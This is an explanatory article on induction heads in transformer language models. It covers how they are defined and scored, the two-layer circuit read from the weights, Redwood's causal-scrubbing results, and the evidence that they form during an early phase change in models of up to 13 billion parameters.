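# Induction heads: carrying a mechanism found in small language models over to large ones

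## What induction heads are and what was projected from small models to large

Induction heads are small components of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They find an earlier occurrence of the word the model has just read and make the model more likely to continue as the text did that time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described them in models of only two layers, which were simple enough for the researchers to work out the mechanism from the models' parameters. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team at the AI company Anthropic, reported heads with matching behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The heads appeared during a short early stretch of training in which the models suddenly got better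 at using the text they had already read. Nobody could work out the mechanism from the larger models' parameters, but Olsson and colleagues proposed, on evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that it was probably present there too and accounted for most of this ability to use earlier text. Inferring a mechanism's presence and function in a large model from a much smaller one is a projection across scale. If such projections are reliable, researchers can study small models to learn about models too large to analyse in the same way.

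### The parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Dursleys", for instance, takes four tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 50,257 of them), and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, also known as weights, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The measure of success is the loss at each position $t$:

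$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that assigns equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats. Lowering the loss by one nat means multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

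Each token starts as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, every layer has two parts, an attention layer followed by an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer. Each part reads the vector at a position and adds its result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel because later layers can read what earlier layers write to it. Two components in different layers can therefore work as a pair. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits.

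Attention heads move information from one position to another, and each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. For the token at position $t$, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector from each position $j$ up to and including $t$. These comparisons produce weights $A_{t,j}$ that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values" from those positions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. Separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what it passes on, so the two can vary independently.

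An MLP layer, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their small models, largely because they had had much less success understanding them. This is a big omission, since GPT-3, their example of a large modern transformer, has an MLP in each of its 96 layers. Olsson and colleagues' main series of models does include MLPs, and ranges from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.

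Studies of induction heads often use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to see what had formed by then. The spacing of checkpoints matters a good deal when the event of interest is early and short. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved 30 checkpoints over one billion tokens of training, the first after 250,000 tokens. They decided against using the public OLMo models, whose first checkpoint comes after four billion tokens, probably too late to show induction heads forming.

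The other tool is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component of a trained model and seeing what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead replaces the output with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

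### How to recognise an induction head

The 2022 definition is based on how a head behaves when the model reads a string of random tokens twice in a row. In *fig seven rope tin fig seven rope tin*, an induction head at the second *fig* attends to *seven*, the token that followed the first *fig*, and raises the logit of *seven*. The usual shorthand is that [A][B] … [A] gives [B], whatever A and B are. The tokens are random so that repetition is the only pattern the head can use. In an English sentence, a head might attend to an earlier word because that word would fit well in the next slot, and an observer could mistake this for induction.

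The definition has two halves, each with its own score. The first is prefix matching, which concerns where the head attends. Call the random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_s$. Position $s+i$ then holds the second copy of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. In the form that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the prefix-matching score is

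$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

or in words, the average share of its attention that the head gives to the right place. A perfect head scores 1. With strings of 50 tokens, now the common choice, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.014. The details vary a little between papers. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, while *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) has 50 tokens repeated once after a start-of-text token, with the score averaged over 40 such sequences.

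The second half is copying. A head could attend to *seven* without affecting the prediction, so the test also has to check that the head's output pushes the model towards *seven*. Researchers take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and apply the unembedding to it directly, skipping the later layers. This gives the head's own contribution to every logit. Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean, discard the negative values, and compute the attended token's share of the remaining boost across all the tokens in the sample. As Aoyama and colleagues point out, this score leaves out anything the head contributes through later layers.

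Both scores are matters of degree, and papers use different cut-offs. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by attention alone. A cut-off by rank on a single score always selects some heads, even in a model where none of them does much induction, so determining whether a model has induction heads at all requires looking at the raw scores.

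A high score on the behavioural test also doesn't show how a head produces the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues could explain this in the two-layer models, where a previous-token head in the earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it, and the induction head reads that information. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay based on six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, warns that many people confuse the two definitions and so believe that somebody has worked out the mechanism in large models. It also suggests that some heads may do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction only when random tokens leave nothing else to do.

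Olsson and colleagues chose the behavioural definition because analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a short essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that behavioural definitions are easier to verify, but a correct mechanistic one supports better predictions, for example about how a head will act on different data or what will break if the head is removed. Such predictions are the most useful ones when projecting from small models to large.

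### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues offered induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning, and researchers use that phrase for two different things.

The better known of the two is few-shot learning. The phrase goes back to the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The prompt contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100 in that paper, and the model has to do the next one with its parameters unchanged. The measure of performance is accuracy. In Yin and Steinhardt's version, each prompt has ten input-output pairs and one query.

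The second meaning concerns loss. Models generally predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones, because they have more to go on. Olsson and colleagues trace the idea of measuring this by position to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their own measure compares the 50th token of a text with the 500th, averaged over many texts:

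$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines the in-context learning score as the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and renamed it the token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. The language and type of document are usually clear by token 50, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token samples.

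Because the measure is a difference between two losses, it does not track how good a model is overall. If one model has losses of 4.0 and 3.5 nats at the two positions and another has 3.0 and 2.5, the second is far better at both, but the difference is 0.5 nats for each model. A model could even raise its score by getting worse at token 50.

The loss-based meaning is also much broader. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that any sequence task where context lowers the loss in a non-trivial way involves some kind of in-context learning, even working out what a pronoun refers to. They see few-shot learning as a fairly narrow subset.

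Two prompts show how the meanings can differ. The first is the opening of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues use as an example. The passage names the Dursleys repeatedly, so when the text reaches "The Durs", a model can predict the next token, "leys", by copying. Ordinary text is full of such repetitions, and a longer text contains more of them, so good copying lowers the loss at token 500 more than at token 50.

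The second prompt comes from Şahin and colleagues: "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, Cairo, does not appear in it. Literal induction hurts here because the current token is a colon and the earlier colons came before *Athens* and *Beijing*, so an induction head would raise the probability of those two. To get Cairo, the model has to pick up the relation and know the capital of Egypt. A model that copies very well but knows little could therefore have a large token-loss difference and fail this prompt, and the reverse could happen with a model that handles relations well but copies badly.

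In some few-shot tasks, the answer is somewhere in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call these tasks extractive, and they call the capitals task abstractive. Their example of an extractive task is "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is *pen*. Even here the literal rule gives *foil*, because that word followed the previous colon.

A single mechanism could cover both meanings if it also matched tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models do this, completing patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. A\* might be a French word and A its English equivalent, in which case the head that copies names could also help translate a sentence. In the capitals prompt, Greece and Athens would be A\* and B\*, and Egypt would be A, leading the head to predict Cairo.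 Without this looser matching, evidence that induction heads explain the token-loss difference has very little bearing on few-shot learning.

### Five claims about large models

Olsson and colleagues sort their evidence by type of model and by whether induction heads account for some of in-context learning or for most of it. A finer division, which is not theirs, makes it easier to follow what became of the projection, because a result can sink one part of it and leave the rest afloat. It consists of five claims about large models:

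- *Existence*: they contain heads that pass the behavioural test.
- *Timing*: these heads form in the phase change, the short early stretch of training in which the token-loss difference jumps.
- *Loss*: the heads produce most of the token-loss difference.
- *Few-shot*: the heads produce most few-shot learning.
- *Same circuit*: the weights implement the heads in the same way as in the two-layer models.

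The claim that induction heads exist in large models is the easiest to test, since the test needs only random tokens and access to the model's internals. The claim would fail if the best heads in large models scored little better on prefix matching than evenly spread attention does, or if the heads that attended to the right token lowered its logit. A model that repeated random strings perfectly without any high-scoring heads would be an awkward case, because the behaviour would have carried over without the component.

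Closely spaced checkpoints would count against the timing claim if they showed prefix-matching scores rising clearly before or after the jump in the token-loss difference, or rising gradually while that difference jumped. Widely spaced checkpoints cannot settle this, because two events between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous. Even a perfect match in time would not show that one caused the other. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results.

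The loss claim is quantitative, and "most" has to mean more than half. It would count against the claim if removing the induction heads from a large model left more than half of the token-loss difference in place. The obvious comparison is removing the same number of random heads. Ablation can understate a head's importance if a second head does the same job, and can overstate it if MLP layers had incidentally come to rely on the head's output. The result also depends on when in training the ablation is done. Other mechanisms could take over later even while the token-loss difference stays level, so a failure in the finished model would not show that the claim was false at the phase change.

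The few-shot claim can be tested by measuring accuracy after removing different heads. The rival explanation involves function vector heads, whose output carries a compact encoding of the task in the prompt. Researchers can extract that encoding and insert it elsewhere to make the model do the task without useful examples. If accuracy held up without the induction heads but collapsed without the function vector heads, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A head can score high as both types, though, so a fair test has to separate the heads that do only one of the two jobs. It would also count against the claim if a model learned few-shot tasks at the usual point in training while remaining poor at copying.

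Only the same-circuit claim requires looking beyond behaviour, either at the weights or at which earlier heads an induction head depends on. An induction head can be built in at least one other way. Olsson and colleagues describe signs in GPT-2 of a mechanism where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A head built this way can fully pass the behavioural test. Finding one in a large model would refute the same-circuit claim for that head but would not affect the other four claims.

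## Reading the circuit in two-layer models

Checking whether a large model has the same circuit as a small one requires an exact description of the small model's circuit. Elhage and colleagues provided this for models with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer, with 64 dimensions per head and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

Without MLPs, the main complication left is the softmax that produces each attention pattern. If researchers record the attention patterns from one run of the model and hold them fixed, everything else is matrix multiplication and addition, apart from biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside as minor. Multiplying out the layers, just as $(1+a)(1+b)$ becomes $1+a+b+ab$, gives a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the logits. Researchers can then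 study each term separately.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, for the queries, keys, values and output. They only ever act in pairs. Write $z_t$ for the residual-stream vector at position $t$. Leaving out a constant scaling, the head's attention score for position $j$ is

$$s_{t,j} = (W_Q z_t)^\top (W_K z_j) = z_t^\top W_{QK}\, z_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

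The softmax turns these scores into the attention weights $A_{t,j}$, and the head adds the following to the residual stream at $t$:

$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_{OV}\, z_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

$W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it passes on from those positions. Elhage and colleagues call these two computations the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

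In the first layer, $z_t$ is just the embedding of the token, a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. Multiplying by $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$ therefore turns the two circuits into tables whose rows and columns are tokens:

$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The OV table shows how much attending to a given token raises or lowers each logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare knowing these tables to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully known but far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

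### What a model can do with no layers or one

A model with no attention layers computes its logits as $W_U W_E$. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it can learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same term, as the path that skips all the layers.

One attention layer adds a term for each head $h$. If $e_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$, the logits at position $t$ are

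$$W_U e_t + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le t} A^{h}_{t,j}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV}\, e_j$$

Each head term links an earlier token A, the current token B and a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram. A head that attends from *in* back to *keep* and makes *mind* more likely as the next token implements "keep … in mind". But what the head copies from *keep* doesn't depend on the current token, so if the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Such errors turned out to be very common in the weights. Skip-trigrams are also not quite independent, because the attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the rest.

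Most heads in the one-layer models copy by attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raising the logits of those tokens. One form of this copying comes close to induction. The tokeniser treats "Ralph" as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" otherwise, for instance after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole word and predict "alph". This works because a single earlier token contains both the part to match and the part to predict.

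In induction proper, these are two separate tokens, and a single standard head cannot connect them. At the final *fig*, an induction head should favour *seven* in *fig seven rope tin fig* and *tin* in *rope seven fig tin fig*. In both strings, *seven* is in position 2, *tin* is in position 4, and the current token, *fig*, is in position 5. A first-layer head's score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions, so $s_{5,2}$ and $s_{5,4}$ are the same in both strings, and so is the ratio of the two attention weights, $e^{\,s_{5,2}-s_{5,4}}$. Whatever its weights, the head therefore favours the same word both times and is wrong once. The key for *seven* doesn't contain the information needed to tell the strings apart, which is the token that came just before *seven*.

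The argument covers only a single standard head. It doesn't apply if the key also includes the preceding token, a change that Olsson and colleagues later made. It also doesn't rule out that many heads in one layer could do the task together, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do it.

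### Building induction out of two heads

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already written to. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, respectively. The induction heads in their two-layer models rely on K-composition.

The string *oak fig seven rope tin lamp sand mile cup fig* has ten tokens, and by induction the next one should be *seven*.

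In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. If it puts nearly all its attention there, the residual stream at position $j$ becomes

$$z_j \approx e_j + W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1} + \text{(output of other heads)}$$

The vector at position 3 now contains the embedding of *seven* and a transformed copy of *fig*. The residual stream has enough dimensions to hold both without much interference.

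The induction head in the second layer computes a query from the final *fig* and compares it with the keys from all ten positions. Substituting the expression for $z_j$ into the formula for the score gives several terms, and the one that matters is

$$s_{t,j} \approx e_t^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$$

This compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrices in the middle give a high score when the two match, the head attends to position 3, because *fig* came just before it. The keys have in effect moved one position later, so the query for *fig* matches the key at *seven*.

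Suppose, for illustration, that this match scores 5 and the other nine positions score 0. The attention on *seven* is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx \frac{148.4}{157.4} \approx 0.94$$

In the last step, the head copies *seven* by adding $0.94\, W_U W^{\text{ind}}_{OV}\, e_{\text{seven}}$ to the logits. If full attention would raise the logit of *seven* by 6 and leave the other logits unchanged, the head raises it by about 5.7, which multiplies the odds of *seven* by almost 290.

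A score of 5 wouldn't be enough in a long text. Against 999 non-matching positions, the match would receive only 13% of the attention and would need a score of about 9.7 to get back to 94%. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied could read 2,048 tokens. When there is no match, the induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

None of these steps depends on which words are involved, so the circuit should also work on text unlike anything in training. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions.

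The researchers also checked whether they had missed something by ignoring V-composition, in which a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head has already moved. Two layers of 12 heads allow 144 such pairs, and many small effects could add up. They removed the contributions of all the pairs at once while keeping the attention patterns fixed, and the loss changed only slightly. They suspected that the pairs might matter much more in larger models.

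### The eigenvalue tests

If this account is right, two products of weight matrices should each match tokens with themselves. The first, $W_E^\top W^{\text{ind}}_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} W_E$, compares the current token with the token before the attended one. The second, $W_U W^{\text{ind}}_{OV} W_E$, is the copying matrix. Each has billions of entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues.

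An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For the copying matrix, a positive eigenvalue means roughly that there is a group of tokens, such as plural nouns, that raise each other's logits when the head attends to them. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The summary score is

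$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The eigenvalue score equals 1 if every eigenvalue of a matrix is positive and is near 0 for a random matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying heads. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored very high on both matching and copying.

Passing this test does not guarantee that every token raises its own logit. The matrix with rows $(4, -3)$ and $(2, -1)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, but its second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average", not as proof.

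They also considered whether the result was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition with the previous-token head. They argued that it was not, because strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. That argument still holds, although they later found a bug in the code that measured composition. The code had computed something much more specific to induction, which hid other connections between heads. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit described above is therefore the minimal version, and even this two-layer model used a more complicated one.

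### How much of the heads' work the circuit explains

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had been studying induction heads too, and Olsson and colleagues published a comment by its researcher Adam Scherlis alongside their paper. Redwood had also found previous-token heads in the first layer of two-layer models and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test what the heads did, its researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and looked at how much of the head's usefulness survived:

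$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's loss. For the previous-token head, the idealised version attended to the previous token and nothing else, and it recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, it attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token, which recovered about 65%. Adding a rule for longer matches, where the last two tokens had both occurred before, recovered another 10%.

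About a quarter of what the induction head contributed therefore came from attention that these rules don't describe. Some of that quarter could be approximate matching, which would fit with Redwood's observation that the copying matrix partly mixed up tokens of similar meaning. Some could be unrelated to induction. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Because it changed only the attention, it also didn't test how well "copying" describes what the head does with the tokens it attends to.

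Redwood's later experiments, in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, were stricter. Causal scrubbing tests a claim about which inputs a component depends on by replacing all its other inputs with inputs from an unrelated text. If the claim is correct, the model's performance should not get worse. The model had two layers of eight heads, and the researchers used only text positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. Giving the two induction heads only unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored inputs from the real text and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this removed.

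| Inputs that the induction heads received from the real text | Loss difference restored |
|---|---|
| Current token for queries and attended token for values; keys through the previous-token head only | 35% |
| The same, plus the typical effect of all first-layer heads on these tokens | 62% |
| The same, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 76% |
| The same, treating three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
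| The same, allowing for some irregular behaviour of the previous-token head | 89% |

The textbook circuit restored only about a third. Testing its parts separately restored 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and only 51% for the queries. Part of the shortfall arises because several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way. The induction heads have adapted to the changed vector, so cutting off those first-layer heads damages the match even though the rule "find the earlier copy and take what follows" may be the same. Using the last three tokens is a more substantial change, because it can alter which earlier passage the head picks.

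The 35% and the 65% come from different experiments and measure different things. Scherlis's figure concerns where the head attends, regardless of how the model works that out, while the scrubbing figure concerns which connections it uses to do so. Some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper guessed roughly the right numbers when Redwood described the scrubbing experiment to them, so they evidently didn't think the minimal circuit was a complete explanation. *Some common confusion about induction heads* considers that circuit probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is mostly right with details missing or only a small part of what they do. If the small model's circuit is this untidy, a large model could hardly have "the same circuit" in every detail. At most, one can reasonably expect the large model to share the core, in which a previous-token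 head shifts the keys and an induction head matches and copies.

### The other circuit, in GPT-2

Even the core of the circuit can vary. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a variant in which the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token. In the ten-token string, this head attends from the final *fig* to the *fig* in position 2 and copies its position into the residual stream at the end of the string. A single head can find this match easily because it only has to compare two tokens. The induction head then turns "position 2" into a query for position 3, attends there and copies *seven*. Because the earlier head contributes to the query, this is Q-composition, and the circuit needs no previous-token head.

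For this to work, the residual stream has to contain position information, and the model needs a way to add one to a position. GPT-2 has both. It adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and according to the essay *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, these vectors lie along a spiral. Each step along a regular spiral is the same rotation and small shift, so one fixed set of weights could move any position forward by one. This makes the second circuit plausible in GPT-2, but it isn't evidence that any particular head works this way.

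The two-layer models could not do this, because Elhage and colleagues added position information only while computing queries and keys, so it never entered the residual stream and no head could copy it. The same is true of rotary attention, a popular way of encoding position. Finding K-composition in these small models is therefore little evidence about which circuit a model like GPT-2 would learn, since GPT-2's design puts position information in the residual stream at any model size. The claim that large models learn the same circuit should be limited to models that keep position out of the residual stream. In other models, one would have to check each induction head. Removing the previous-token heads should disable an induction head that relies on K-composition, but not one that relies on copied position information.

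### From weights to behaviour

Olsson and colleagues later acknowledged that the 2021 paper had used "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They needed something more definite, and reading the weights was no longer practical for larger models. An attention-only model with two layers of 12 heads has $13^2 = 169$ paths from input to output, because at each layer a path goes through one of the heads or skips them all. A model with 40 such layers would have about $10^{44}$. MLPs add a further difficulty because one can't multiply matrices through their nonlinear activation function, and they hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

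A definition based on attention and logits avoids all this. It also allows a fair test of the larger hypothesis that induction heads do most of in-context learning, because it identifies them by a narrow copying test and leaves open whether they do more. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the new scores agreed well with the weights. The copying score tracked the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score tracked those of the QK circuit's previous-token term.

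A drawback of this test is that heads with the same scores can do different things. *Some common confusion about induction heads* gives an example from research on how the smallest GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. Four of the heads involved were in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying. Two of them wrote the name into the prediction, while the other two contributed indirectly by supplying information to later heads. The test also misses heads. In a comment under the essay, its author reports that some heads in the same model depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores, and that nobody knew what they were doing.

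Even heads that clearly perform induction can follow different rules. If a word has occurred several times with different continuations, "attend to what came next" fits more than one position. Saanum (2025) found that, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, some induction heads attend more to the latest continuation and others to the first, while for some, attention also depends on what came before the repeated word. When a random string is repeated only once, almost every token has a single earlier continuation, so these heads would look alike.

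## Watching the heads form in models of up to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues could look for induction heads in 34 models, at many points during training and at the end, because they used a test that doesn't depend on reading weights.

The models belong to four series. Two consist of small transformers with one to six layers, with MLPs in the first series and without them in the second. Anthropic also trained a second set of both series on internet books alone. The third series has only one- and two-layer models, for an experiment with altered attention keys. The fourth consists of six "full-scale" models, which the company used in several research projects.

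| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

The full-scale models differ from the small ones in more than size. They were trained on an improved version of the data, and some of their heads can attend only to nearby positions.

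The checkpoints differ much more. Each small model trained on about 10 billion tokens and has 200 checkpoints, one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have only 15 each (14 for the largest), most of them at steps that double (32, 64, 128 and so on). Around the time the heads form, the checkpoints fall at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step increased after 2.1 billion tokens, so their next checkpoint came at 4.3 billion or later.

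At every checkpoint, the researchers measured the model's loss on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. They also calculated the heads' prefix-matching scores, averaged over ten random sequences.

### What changed together

In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats at first, jumps to about 0.4 early in training, and stays there until the end. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with at most 1.16 times before the jump. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final difference forms during the jump, which implies that it usually started below 0.1. Before the jump, the loss also largely stops falling around the 50th token of a text, whereas afterwards it keeps falling well beyond that.

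Prefix-matching scores rise abruptly over the same stretch of training. For the larger models, the plots follow a sample of 100 heads, biased towards those with high scores, so the plots show when induction heads form but not what share of a model's heads they make up.

The training loss also has a bump at this point. Normally, each billion tokens lowers the loss by less than the previous billion did. During the phase change, the improvement speeds up for a while, which happens nowhere else in training. The loss is an average over everything the model predicts, and Olsson and colleagues note that even learning to do arithmetic would change the curve too little to see. A visible bump therefore suggests that the model's predictions changed on a lot of ordinary text.

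The last sign comes from principal component analysis, a method for finding the few directions along which data varies most. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts and used those losses as the coordinates of a point in 10,000-dimensional space. Plotted along the two main directions, each model's path through training turned sharply during the phase change. Nobody has worked out what the two directions represent. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the first might be overall loss, since the models move along it steadily. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2022 paper, liked the idea, but neither could explain the second direction, in which the path turns. The turn is evidence of a change in what the models were learning, but it doesn't show that the change was induction.

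One-layer models never form induction heads, their token-loss difference stays small, and their loss curves have no bump. In the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from those of one-layer models at the phase change. These differences fit the circuit well, since it needs two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues still call the comparison "pretty weak evidence" by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

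The bump, the token-loss difference and the turning path are not fully independent signs, because all three come from the same models' losses on the same texts. They are better described as a single change in the losses that coincides with a change in the heads.

The kind of text on which the losses changed connects the two more specifically. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models mostly got better at predicting sequences that had already occurred, such as the "leys" in later mentions of the Dursleys. They also got worse at one token, in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs", and after the phase change the models predicted "Dursley" again. Many kinds of progress could help a model with repeated names, but an induction head would make exactly this mistake. Olsson and colleagues present the passage as an anecdote. It shows that copying was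 part of what the models learned in the phase change, though not how large a part.

### When it happened

The main text of the paper by Olsson and colleagues places the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. For the small models, the section on model details gives about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The web version has "13 billion" here, evidently because a dash went missing, since the small models' training ended at about 10 billion tokens. The PDF has the correct range.

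The paper doesn't explain why the two ranges differ. The large models' checkpoints are too far apart to help much, because a change at 2.2 billion tokens and one at 4.2 billion would both first appear at the same checkpoint. The small models have about 40 checkpoints in a window of 2 billion tokens. The claim that induction heads form in the phase change is therefore well supported in the small models, but in the large ones it holds only to within about a factor of two in the amount of training.

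A shared training schedule could explain why many models change at about the same time. The small models' schedule had two relevant events. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was reduced at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change. The warm-up, the initial period in which the size of the training updates increases, ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the small models' window. Olsson and colleagues conclude that no scheduled change appears to be responsible. The one-layer models support this conclusion, since they went through the same warm-up without a phase change.

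### The same 0.4 nats at every size

Once a model has gone through the phase change, its token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats, whatever its size and however much longer it trains. By this measure, which Olsson and colleagues chose, a model with 13 billion parameters makes no better use of a long text than a model with two layers, although one would expect it to.

The result also holds for positions other than the 50th and 500th. When the researchers compared the loss at position 8,192, the last that the models could read, with the loss at various earlier positions, the difference again varied only slightly with model size. For some of the earlier positions, the small models did slightly better on this measure.

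The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. According to Nanda's reading of the results, which he gave on AXRP, the 13-billion-parameter model is about 1 nat better than the 13-million-parameter one at token 10 and about 1.2 nats better at token 100. At token 8,000 the gap is about the same or very slightly smaller.

Suppose the small model typically gives the correct token a probability of 2% at position 50. A large model that is 1.2 nats better gives it 6.6%. If both then improve by 0.4 nats, the small model reaches 3% and the large one 9.9%. The large model has gained far more in percentage points, but both improvements give the same token-loss difference.

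Olsson and colleagues think the second improvement is probably harder to achieve. A large model has already made the easy predictions from the first few tokens and its knowledge of the world, so the predictions left to improve using the rest of the text are more difficult. In their view, this makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking". This argument doesn't explain why the greater ability and the greater difficulty cancel out so precisely across a thousandfold range of model sizes, which they describe as still a mystery.

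The result puzzled others too. *transformer circuits*, a forum post from the time of the 2021 paper, calls it extremely surprising, because larger models visibly do more interesting things with their context. Its author suspected that the loss curve might contain later phase changes that were hard to see. In 2023, Nanda still had no good explanation and said that he "would not have predicted this". He guessed that much of what large models can do with distant text is useful too rarely to affect the average loss.

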